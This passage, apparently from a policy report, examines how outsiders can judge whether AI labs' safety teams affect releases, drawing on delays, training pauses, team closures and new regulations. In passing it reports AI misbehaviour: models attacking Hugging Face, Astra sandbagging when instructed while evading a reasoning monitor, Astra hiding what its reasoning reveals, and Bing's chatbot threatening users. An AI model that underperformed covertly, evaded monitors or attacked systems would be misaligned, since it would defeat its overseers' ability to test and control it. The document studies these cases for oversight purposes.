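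The way the restriction ended supports the safety explanation. On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for trusted partners only. Anthropic says Fable 5 has extra safeguards in areas like biology and cybersecurity, some of which Mythos 5 lacks. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain risky requests to an older, weaker model. Anthropic accepted that this would also divert some legitimate scientific and security requests. A chip shortage doesn't explain why the company chose to divert risky requests in particular.

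It may still explain part of the timing. Money may too, since Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for its share offering just over a week before the June release. The company probably lost about two months of wider sales because of the restriction, but it also got a lot of publicity for a model supposedly too dangerous to sell. The 24-hour internal review caused a delay of one day.

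### The August 2026 training pause

News reports in August 2026 linked a pause in OpenAI's training to a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for its Astra model. OpenAI's own statements confirm the pause, but the order of events was less tidy:

- On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra *might* have reached the Critical level.
- On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.
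- On 28 August it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September it announced that it now believed Astra was Critical.
- On 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company slowed down before the requirement clearly applied, which suggests that someone used judgement. It also restarted the large run four days before announcing that the model was Critical.

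OpenAI's statements don't identify anyone who asked for the pause, and many things other than safety staff could have caused it. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and outside experts were arguing in July that the company might already have crossed its own red lines. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A government order seems less likely, because a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

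OpenAI's explanations are not fully consistent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", Fortune (2026) reported. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training after that incident to harden its training infrastructure. Both can be true if the incident sped up work that staff already wanted, but then it is unclear how much credit the staff should get.

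OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored. A company wouldn't normally accept such expense and delays for appearances alone, though one facing a new law might.

OpenAI's test results don't show how much the pause achieved. Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems, Astra never tried, while Sol tried in 56% of runs. Measuring the pause's effect would require results for Astra from before and after it, because most of the improvement over Sol could have come earlier.

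### Two thinner records

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years. Anyone would be able to download the model's weights, the numbers it runs on, and use them. Sam Altman wrote that the company needed "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and that nobody could take the weights back after release. AiNews notes that OpenAI had expected to launch the following week, and that rivals such as Moonshot AI were releasing powerful open models at the time. OpenAI may therefore have wanted to improve its model as well as test it.

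OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later. It also published a study in which its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. The study fits Altman's explanation, but it doesn't show whether safety staff asked for the delay or what they would have done if the results had been worse.

In an older case, Google announced in December 2018 that it would not sell a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through technical and policy questions. It had published its AI principles six months earlier. Amazon and Microsoft already sold such services, so Google was giving up business. The following year it released a narrower product that recognized celebrities and was open only to approved media companies.

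Google attributed the decision to its internal review process but didn't name the people who had objected. The company was also under strong pressure from its employees, thousands of whom had protested that year against its work on a military drone project, and from civil liberties groups campaigning against police use of facial recognition. The reviewers may have persuaded the executives, but the executives might have made the same decision without them.

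| Case | Who objected | Who decided | Outcome | Cost to the company | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Expert testers | Not named | Overruled; rolled back after launch | A hurried rollback and bad publicity | User complaints, for the rollback |
| Open-weight model, 2025 | Not named | Not named; Altman announced it | Delayed by under four weeks | Unknown | Rivals' open models |
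| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Not named | Not named | Restricted to partners | About two months of wider sales | Compute; later, the White House |
| Training pause, 2026 | Not named | Not named | Paused, then resumed | Large, by OpenAI's account | The framework, the Hugging Face attack, lawmakers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Researchers | Not named | Abandoned | Probably modest | Political pressure |
| Google facial recognition, 2018 | Not named | Not named | Held back; narrower product later | Sales to rivals | Employee and public protest |

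None of the published accounts clearly identifies who made the decision. The companies have disclosed their concerns and usually what they did, so this omission looks more like a habit of corporate writing than deliberate secrecy. Still, who made the decision would be the most useful detail for judging whether a safety team has power, because a release that the head of safety stopped is better evidence than one that the chief executive stopped after bad press.

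### Published review counts

Single cases can't show how often safety staff change a product. Measuring that requires the number of reviews and their outcomes, and few companies have published either.

When Google announced its facial recognition decision, it said it had carried out more than 100 reviews under its AI principles. Most projects complied. Google modified some, including research on reading speech from lip movements, and held back a small number. It gave no figures for these groups, so reviewers might have changed 5% of the projects or 40%.

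Microsoft requires employees to report sensitive uses of AI, such as those that could affect a person's legal position or cause injury, to a central team. Its 2024 transparency report counted more than 900 submissions since 2019, including 300 in 2023. The 2023 figure is about double the average of roughly 150 a year from 2019 to 2022. Microsoft described several cases in detail but did not give the share that the team had changed or refused. Without that share, the count measures the team's workload but, like headcount, does not measure its effect on releases.

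Even a published refusal rate would be hard to interpret. Suppose product teams submit 100 projects and reviewers refuse 20. Having learned from those refusals, the teams drop 15 similar projects the next year before submitting them. Reviewers then refuse five of the remaining 85, so the refusal rate falls from 20% to 6% because the review is working. A critic could cite the same fall as proof that the reviewers had become too lenient. The number of projects that teams withdrew or redesigned before review would help show which explanation is right, but someone has to record it at the time.

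Both companies' reviews covered products and customers' projects as well as new models. A team that regularly turns away customers who want surveillance systems may have no say over the launch of the company's main model, which is worth far more money.

### Which cases become public

In five of the six cases, the company ended up holding something back. Outsiders learn of accepted and rejected objections in different ways, so this count doesn't show that AI companies accept most objections.

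Let *p* be the share of serious objections that management accepts, *v* the chance that an accepted objection becomes public, and *w* the chance that an overruled one does. Among the cases that outsiders know about, the ratio of accepted to overruled objections is

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *v* / *w*.

In an invented example, one lab accepts 75% of its safety staff's objections but rarely discusses them, so only 5% of the accepted objections become public. Overruled staff sometimes talk to journalists, so 30% of the overruled objections become public. The publicly known cases therefore include one accepted objection for every two overruled (3 × 1/6 = 1/2). A second lab accepts only 25% of objections, but it announces its delays and keeps its staff quiet, so 30% of accepted objections and 5% of overruled ones become public. Its publicly known cases include two accepted objections for every one overruled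 (1/3 × 6 = 2). Anyone who judged by the known cases would wrongly conclude that the second lab accepts a larger share of objections than the first.

People usually worry about the first lab's problem, because conflicts are more likely to leak. The second lab's problem affects the cases here more, because most of them became public through the companies' own announcements. The GPT-4o testers are the exception, since we know about their doubts only because the update failed in front of hundreds of millions of people and OpenAI had to explain why. If the model had been slightly annoying instead of alarming, those doubts would probably never have become public.

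Labs can also disclose changes late. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By 2 September, it had revealed that it, like OpenAI, had temporarily paused some advanced training (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anyone who compared the two labs in August would have recorded a pause only at OpenAI.

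A better method is to start from a list of releases instead of a list of stories. The list includes every major model that a lab launched or was known to be preparing in a given period, even the many for which there is no change by safety staff to record. Between September and mid-November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. Knowing that it abandoned one of six models is more informative than a single striking story, although the list still omits any model that OpenAI dropped without telling anyone.

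### A team that never refuses

Most releases will have no known objection from safety staff. As with an unused veto, this may mean that the team is powerless or that engineers fixed the problems early, and the absence of refusals is almost no evidence of which.

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab's safety team is equally likely to be influential or powerless. Suppose also that an influential team has an 80% chance of going a year without a formal refusal, and a powerless team has a 95% chance. After a year with no refusals, the chance that the team is influential falls only from 50% to 46%.

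Suppose the outsider can also see the test records for four releases. In three of them, staff reported a serious fault and engineers removed it before launch. If such a fix occurs in 70% of releases when the team is influential and 20% when it is powerless, the chance that the team is influential rises to 93%. The percentages are invented and the calculation treats the four releases as independent, but any plausible figures would give a similar contrast.

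The records would have to show that the safety staff's warning came before the change. A dated message that a tester wrote before anyone knew how the launch would go is much better evidence than the tester's memory of it a year later. The records should also show a change that addresses the warning, followed by a repeat of the same test on the same model. If the model deceives its users in 12% of runs in one round and 2% in the next, the messages between the rounds should show who asked for the change. Dated warnings followed by identical results and an on-time launch would point strongly to a powerless team.

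Records with no warnings are harder to interpret. The model may have been safe, the testers may have missed problems, or they may have stopped recording them because it never helped. An outsider could distinguish these only by testing the model after release and checking for serious faults that the lab's staff had never recorded.

A delay that loses revenue is also good evidence that management will listen to safety staff, because a company that only wants to look careful will choose cheaper gestures. But counting only expensive delays would be unfair to the best teams. When staff catch a fault early enough for engineers to fix it in an afternoon, the fix costs the company almost nothing and there is no delay to find. These early fixes are good evidence that staff and engineers work well together, but a lab could have that cooperation without a management that listens, or the reverse.

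The event that ended a delay often helps explain why it happened. If testers caused the delay, the release should follow a new safeguard or a better test result, as the release of Fable 5 did. If a shortage of chips caused it, the release should follow new computing capacity, and until then the company would probably limit how much every customer could use instead of blocking particular kinds of request. Delays caused by official objections tend to end with an official decision. When a model comes out in the United States but not in Europe, lawyers are the most likely cause, since a model that can break into a hospital's computers is equally dangerous in both places.

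## Reading layoffs, mergers and disbanded teams

Outsiders seldom learn that a safety team changed a release, but they usually learn when a company closes the team, because former members talk and reporters already know the team's name. Since 2020 AI companies have closed at least six well-known safety and ethics teams and dismissed the leaders of a seventh. Critics nearly always said the company was cutting safety, and the company nearly always replied that the work would continue elsewhere. Counting the old team's members can't settle these arguments, because the count falls to zero whether the company moves 30 people into its product groups or fires them.

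### Seven reorganizations

| Date | Team | Size | Company's reason | Where the work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google, Ethical AI | No official figure | Google said one leader had resigned and the other had broken its rules | The team continued inside a new responsible-AI centre |
| November 2022 | Twitter, machine-learning ethics | Small; all but one member lost their jobs | Heavy losses across the company | No named successor |
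| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, about seven at the end | Part of 10,000 job cuts | Product teams and the Office of Responsible AI |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Not published | To bring staff closer to product development | Mostly the generative AI product group |
| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | About 25 | To integrate the work across research | Other research teams |
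| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Not published | Not stated; its leader was leaving | Economic research to the chief economist, the rest unspecified |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Six or seven | Routine reorganization | Similar work in teams OpenAI didn't name |

(AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

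Only the Twitter case is simple. Elon Musk cut about half the company's staff within days of buying it and named nobody to take over the team's work.

Google's AI ethics team kept its name but lost both of its leaders. Timnit Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said Google had fired her. Two months later, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. In May 2021, the new head of responsible AI, Marian Croak, said Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. Judged by headcount, this plan was a big improvement, but it came a few months after Google parted with the two people who had built the team.

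Microsoft closed its team in two steps. In October 2022 it moved most members elsewhere in the company, and an executive told them that senior managers badly wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. The following March it laid off the seven or so who remained. Microsoft still had its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company rules and reviews sensitive uses. The company moved most of the team into product work, but it also laid off the rest while rushing to release new models.

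### Cut, or built in

The breakup of OpenAI's Superalignment team is the easiest to read as a retreat from safety. Morris (2024) reported that OpenAI folded the remaining members into its wider research. Lawfare wrote that the best explanation was that OpenAI was "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". Both of the team's leaders had just left, one complaining in public, and the team had never received most of the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

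Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, argued for the other reading in a July 2026 memo that Zeff saw while reporting for Wired. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Gizmodo offered a similarly generous interpretation, that the industry is young and the points at which a model needs checking keep changing.

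A company would say it was integrating safety whether or not it was, so its announcement is almost no evidence. The timing is a little more informative. OpenAI closed Superalignment days after its leaders resigned, and it closed AGI Readiness as its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving. If OpenAI had moved the work into other teams for engineering reasons, it would be odd for both closures to coincide with leaders' departures. More likely, each team had depended on one or two people with enough standing to protect it. Mission Alignment doesn't fit this pattern, because its leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed on as "chief futurist" and left five months later.

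Team names can mislead too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a team that OpenAI created to promote its stated mission, which is a different job from Superalignment's, finding out how to control a superhuman model. Gizmodo's timeline treats Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to Superalignment, which makes it look as if a group of 25 had shrunk to seven and then to nothing. Mission Alignment's end doesn't show what happened to Superalignment's work, which has to be traced directly.

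### Five tests

The following questions help to distinguish a team that a company has moved from one it has lost:

- Does each of the team's duties have a named owner?
- Did the team's decision right survive?
- Did the staff stay?
- Did the tests and reports continue?
- Does anyone still see all the risks together?

The list of a team's duties should come from a source that predates its closure, such as the announcement that created it, because afterwards a company will tend to describe only the duties it kept. Saying that the work went to "other teams" doesn't identify who is responsible for it. Brundage said that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, would take over part of AGI Readiness's work, but Fortune (2024) noted that he didn't specify where the other staff were going. OpenAI gave even less detail about Mission Alignment. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team,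 Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* reports that the company disclosed neither the new placements nor the reporting lines.

The person chosen to take over a disbanded team's work may not stay long. After closing its Superalignment team, OpenAI put its co-founder John Schulman in charge of alignment research, but he left for Anthropic less than three months later.

Most of the teams in the table had no known decision rights over releases. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, for example, advised product designers, while the Office of Responsible AI ran the compulsory reviews. When Microsoft closed the team, the designers lost a source of advice, but the closure didn't change who had the formal power to refuse a project.

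Staff numbers are more revealing, provided someone checks them again after six months or a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained by August. He described them as individually giving up. This is one former employee's estimate, and he chose whom to include. Still, a group of 30 with ordinary turnover of 15% a year would lose about three people in eight months, and by his count about 14 left the company rather than moving to other teams.

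A company can publish reports under the same title for years, so judging whether testing continued requires comparing their contents. Before the layoffs, Twitter's ethics team published unflattering research on the company's products, including a 2021 study that found Twitter's algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in most of the countries it examined. No comparable studies followed the layoffs, though the company later published risk assessments that European law requires.

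The last question matters most when a company splits a team by subject. Each new group can do its job well and still miss a danger that appears only when someone combines two groups' results.

A company can meet the first criterion by issuing a press release. Keeping experienced staff and designing new tests take more effort, so they are better evidence that the safety work has continued.

### OpenAI in the summer of 2026

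Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's board safety committee, testified in the spring that the company had separate teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy, as well as some that carry out investigations, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). He also said other teams were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done.

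In the second week of July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues he was leaving. OpenAI had just put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose role expanded from vice president of research to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had now placed safety under a research leader twice in less than two years.

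In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied the report the next day.

In both accounts, the work continues, with different senior people responsible for different kinds of catastrophic risk. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro no longer heads Preparedness, and neither account mentions a successor.

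The dispute is about whether these people still form a team. Engadget came to accept that Scandinaro's exit was the only change, and apologized for its first version of the story. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The disagreement may partly be over the word "team". If three risk leaders report directly to Jain, with no head of Preparedness in between, a reporter could reasonably write that the team is gone even if the company is right that the same people just have a new boss. Neither side has said whether the three groups still plan their tests together and share a computing budget, which would be more useful to know.

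OpenAI's earlier statements make the change even harder to measure. In April 2025 a spokesperson described preparedness work as spread across several teams, yet Kolter listed a Preparedness team about a year later. OpenAI may have reassembled the team in between, or the team may have existed all along while other teams shared the work. In the second case, less changed in July than the headlines suggested.

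OpenAI also gave two reasons for disbanding the team. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". Engadget reports that OpenAI described the change as part of streamlining before it goes public. Both reasons could be true, but only a wish to look lean to investors would be a reason to break up a team that was working well.

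### The tests applied to Preparedness

OpenAI passes most of the first test. The risk leaders it mentioned in its reply cover the three categories its framework tracks. It named only Jain, so outsiders can't tell who the other three are or whether they have changed. The framework also lists dangers that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds, such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI didn't say in its statement who is responsible for those.

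The Safety Advisory Group kept its right to be consulted, though that right was never strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes a new alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it widely. Later that month, OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers objected, which is the best sign that safety staff still had some influence under the new arrangement.

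Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the departures from OpenAI of Heidecke, Achiam, the ethics chief Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams and chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025. By early October OpenAI had also lost David Robinson and the three safety researchers it said had broken its rules, bringing the total to eight in about three months. A staff of 200 with 15% annual turnover would lose seven or eight people in that time, so the number alone isn't alarming, though reporters will have missed the departures of less prominent people.

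Those who left were notably senior. Preparedness has had three heads since 2024: Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Scandinaro. Each change weakens the team's standing with colleagues, and Superalignment's experience suggests that standing helps determine which teams get computing power.

OpenAI does well on testing and reporting. The Astra system card contains results for all three tracked categories, and OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biological and chemical risks, and below High for self-improvement. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, which makes the model harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists further reports from the autumn, covering image, voice and cybersecurity products as well as updates to the main models. The card for GPT-6.2 appeared about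 six weeks after Robinson resigned.

Britain's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and couldn't complete its tests of whether the model evades monitoring while working as an agent. The reason could be the reorganization, the short release cycles Chen described, or the institute's own workload.

The system card also gives an example of why somebody needs to see all the risks together. OpenAI's researchers told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

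This finding came from work on monitoring, but it matters to the biology testers. They placed Astra below the Critical level partly because it scored below the threshold on four tests, and a low score is weaker evidence if the model could have underperformed on purpose. Astra underperformed in the sandbagging experiment because the researchers told it to, so there is no particular reason to think it did so deliberately on the biology tests. But someone has to know about both results to judge how far to trust the rating.

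TNW originally wrote that no single team now had a complete overview. After OpenAI's reply, it would be fairer to say that one executive, Jain, has one, along with the Safety Advisory Group. Jain may not have much time to study it, because OpenAI released five models in the GPT-6 family between 3 September and 17 November, about one every two weeks.

### Before and after

If closing a safety team does harm, the effect might appear in the company's testing, disclosure or incidents. Nobody has shown such an effect for any of these reorganizations, and the few available figures are hard to interpret.

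The closest thing to a time series is Microsoft's count of the sensitive uses of AI that employees submit for review. In 2023, the year the company laid off the last of its Ethics and Society team, the count was about double its earlier average. By that measure, scrutiny increased after the closure. But a different office ran the reviews, and Microsoft added generative AI to its main products that year. If, for example, the number of projects that needed a review tripled while the number of reviews doubled, a smaller share of projects would have been reviewed.

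Even the date that separates before from after is uncertain. Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed users in February 2023 by threatening some of them and declaring its love to a journalist. That was after the October reorganization, when most of the ethics team moved, and before the March layoffs. A critic and a defender of the company could choose different dates and disagree about whether the incident happened before or after the team shrank.

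After Superalignment closed, OpenAI disclosed more in one case and less in another. Its report on the o1 model later in 2024 included outside tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The following April it released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Superalignment did long-term research and wasn't responsible for launch reports, so its closure probably explains neither change. The closure can't have caused the rushed tests of GPT-4o either, because they took place before it.

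In August 2025, 21 months after Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team, Reuters reported that the company's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules document was genuine and removed the passages. The reorganization may not explain this failure, because Meta still had a chief ethicist, who Reuters reported was among those who had approved the rules. A separate team might have objected, but it might also never have seen the document.

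Disbanding OpenAI's Preparedness team can't have caused the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Staff linked suspicious activity to one of the company's own evaluations on 27 June, about two weeks before news of the safety merger and a month before the reported end of the Preparedness team. CTech notes that Anthropic and Meta also reported similar behaviour by their models that summer, which suggests an industry-wide cause, such as more capable agents or weak test environments.

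Even when the dates are clear, serious incidents are too rare for a before-and-after comparison to show much. A lab might have two in the six months before a reorganization and five in the six months after. If the risk hadn't changed and the seven incidents fell at random across the year, the chance of five or more in the second half would still be 23%. If the lab's agents had done twice as much work in the second half, with the same risk per task, the chance would be 57%.

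Companies don't reorganize at random times. One that reorganizes after an unusually bad month will probably have a better month next, whatever it did. One that reorganizes to handle fast growth will probably have more incidents because it has more customers. Reported incidents can also increase because detection has improved. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack, so it should now notice unauthorized behaviour that it would have missed in May. Conversely, a company that weakened its safety staff might report fewer incidents because it detects fewer.

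The effects may also take a long time to appear. OpenAI released Astra about five weeks after the reported change to Preparedness, so people working under the old arrangement must have designed many of its tests. A good system card in September is therefore weak evidence about what the new arrangement will produce.

### What leaves with the people

If a team was purely ceremonial, closing it removes very little safety capacity. The lab detects, fixes and holds back as many problems as before, and outsiders lose a reassurance they were wrong to rely on. The closure is an improvement in one respect, because it makes the organization chart more accurate.

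But on Meyer and Rowan's theory, a company under outside pressure has good reason to keep a ceremonial team, because closing it would damage the company's legitimacy. When a company closes one anyway, something else has usually changed. The company may no longer care about the approval of the people the team reassured, as seems to have been true of Twitter's new owner. It may have a newer structure, such as a published framework, that impresses those people more. Or the team may have been obstructing someone's plans, in which case it wasn't purely ceremonial.

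Closing a team that did useful work is harder to detect, because its duties can continue on paper after the people who knew how to do them have left. Tests of dangerous capabilities, for example, go out of date as models improve, and OpenAI reports that two of the four tests it uses for High biological capability may already be too easy to be very informative. A lab that had lost the people who designed such tests could keep running them for another year. Its reports would contain the usual tables, and few readers would notice that the scores no longer measured the danger. This means-ends decoupling can develop without anyone deciding to neglect safety.

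After a reorganization, then, it makes sense to look for new tests. OpenAI had some in September 2026. It replaced two old biology tests with three new ones. According to its account of Astra's development, it also worried that the model might have seen the answers to an existing cybersecurity test, so it built another from 20 recently disclosed flaws in browser software. It labelled that test June to August 2026. It based a third kind of test on the Hugging Face attack, which it had disclosed only in July. At least some people who could invent a good test were therefore still at OpenAI during or after the summer's changes.

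That counts in favour of integration, and it is better evidence than either the Financial Times headline or the company's denial. The departures count against it, especially if the researchers who built the September tests also leave, as Heidecke and Agarwal did. An outsider could check by comparing the people credited on OpenAI's newest tests with those credited on its earlier ones, where it names them. They could also check whether the biology tests that were nearly useless in September are still in use a year later.

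## What to ask a lab to disclose, and how to weigh the answers

In September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (the parent of xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which each promised to have an internal team that monitors the safety of its AI models. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI in general. On 3 December, at a meeting with the Trump administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to have these teams by 31 December 2026. Anyone who checks in January will probably find that each company has a team, but that will be useful only if the accord requires a team that can do something.

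### What the accord requires

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in an accord that has one page of text and one of signatures. A company should monitor what its models can do and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the faults it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator should independently check the same things, and an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone involved.

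The accord's internal team therefore has a narrower job than the safety staff as a whole. Its job is to ensure that "all of the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a similar team that would continually assess a lab's risk management. But Schuett's team would report directly to the board and be independent of senior management, and the accord doesn't ask for that independence.

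It also sets no minimum size or budget for the team and gives it no power over a release. The team has to make sure that the company fixes its faults, but it can only ask, because it has no right to refuse anything. The wording has also become weaker. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the September text called for companies to "empower" a team. The White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls for them to "form" one, which a company can do with an announcement.

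The other deadlines are no more demanding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists an outside auditor and a timetable for technical controls, both due by 31 December, and minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review their compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A committee that met in January could therefore truthfully report that its company had complied, because the team existed and the auditor was under contract.

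The accord creates no legal obligations, although President Trump called it morally binding. Those involved did not hide how little it demands. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it "deliberately light-touch" and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described it as only "a start".

OpenAI and Anthropic could keep the promise by pointing to people they already employ, but xAI might have to hire some, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no meaningful safety team there. So the accord could make a difference at the company that has done least. The precedent from banking is discouraging, though, because the risk officers that banks had to appoint after 2010 had no measurable effect on risk.

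The auditor could be a better source of information than the team, depending on who gets the job. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the auditing trade, argues for rules that protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The worry is reasonable, because each company chooses and presumably pays its own auditor, and an auditor who promises a quick, friendly review by January will charge less than one who wants to read the test records.

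### Europe, California and the Justice Department

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing whether the people responsible for risk can do anything about it. Working groups led by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others drafted its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which covers the most advanced models. Companies that sign must assign responsibility for overseeing these models' risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The simplest way to comply includes giving the monitoring job to an executive who isn't also responsible for research or product development. Management must also make sure that the people with these jobs have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power.

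Those are nearly the right things to ask about, and a team of 200 under the head of product would fail the independence condition. The word "appropriate" is the weakness, because the code gives no number of people or chips, so a company can defend almost any allocation until the EU's AI Office disagrees. The office gained the power to fine developers of these models only in August 2026. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, though it must still show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

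California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that ensures they follow it, but it doesn't require them to have a safety team. A developer that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law therefore targets policy-practice decoupling, where a lab doesn't do what its policy says, but a lab can avoid this by promising very little.

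SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel through which employees who assess these risks can report a serious danger. Developers must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, so an employee can reach the directors even if the lab's own policy provides no right of appeal. But if an employee files a report ten days before a launch, the directors may not see it until after the launch.

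The best questions come from the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024), though it isn't mainly about AI. It guides prosecutors who are deciding how to treat a company suspected of a crime, and warns them about the "paper program", which is close to what Meyer and Rowan would call a ceremonial structure. Under the heading of autonomy and resources, prosecutors ask how compliance staff compare with other departments in rank, pay and access to decision-makers, and how many have left. They also ask whether managers have refused the staff's requests for resources, and why, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because compliance staff objected.

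These questions are about events, so a company can't answer them with an organization chart. But prosecutors ask them after something has gone wrong, when they can demand the records and threaten charges. A journalist or customer who asked a lab the same questions today could expect two or three flattering examples.

| Rule | What it asks about staff | Could a ceremonial team satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
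| White House accord | A team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Easily |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the company follows; a channel for warnings | Yes, if the framework promises little |
| EU code of practice | A risk executive outside research and product; appropriate people, money, information and computing power | With difficulty, if the AI Office checks |
| Justice Department guidance | Rank, pay, departures, refused requests, deals stopped or changed | Hardly, once prosecutors have the records |

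The easiest of these rules may become the most important, because the accord's signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress enacted them without adding anything, the companies' idea of a proper safety structure would become the legal standard, much as the grievance procedures in Edelman's research became evidence of fair employment.

### Six things to ask for

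A better request would cover a full year and ask every lab for the same six things:

- **Staff by function:** the full-time equivalents who work on alignment research, dangerous-capability testing, safeguards, and policy or ethics review, with each person in one category only.
- **Decision rights:** who can refuse a release, who appoints and dismisses that person, who can overrule them, and which of the year's releases the right covered.
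- **Overrides:** how often management went ahead against written advice from safety staff, who decided, and for what reason.
- **Testing days:** the time between the testers' first access to the final version of each model and the decision to release it, and the same figure for wide use inside the company.
- **Compute share:** the chip-hours that safety work used, and what fraction that was of research compute and of all compute.
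- **Turnover:** how many of the safety staff employed on 1 January still did safety work there on 31 December, with senior staff shown separately.

A lab could manipulate every one of these disclosures. Staff figures are the easiest to manipulate, because a manager can move an engineer who makes a model follow instructions better from "product" to "alignment" without changing the engineer's work. Fixed categories help a little. It would help more to require a lab that changes a definition to report last year's total under both the old and new versions.

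A lab can give someone a decision right that never applies. For example, it might give the head of safety a veto over any model that crosses a danger threshold, but let the chief executive decide whether a model has crossed it. This is why the list includes a question about which releases the right covered. If it covered none, the head of safety could not have used the veto.

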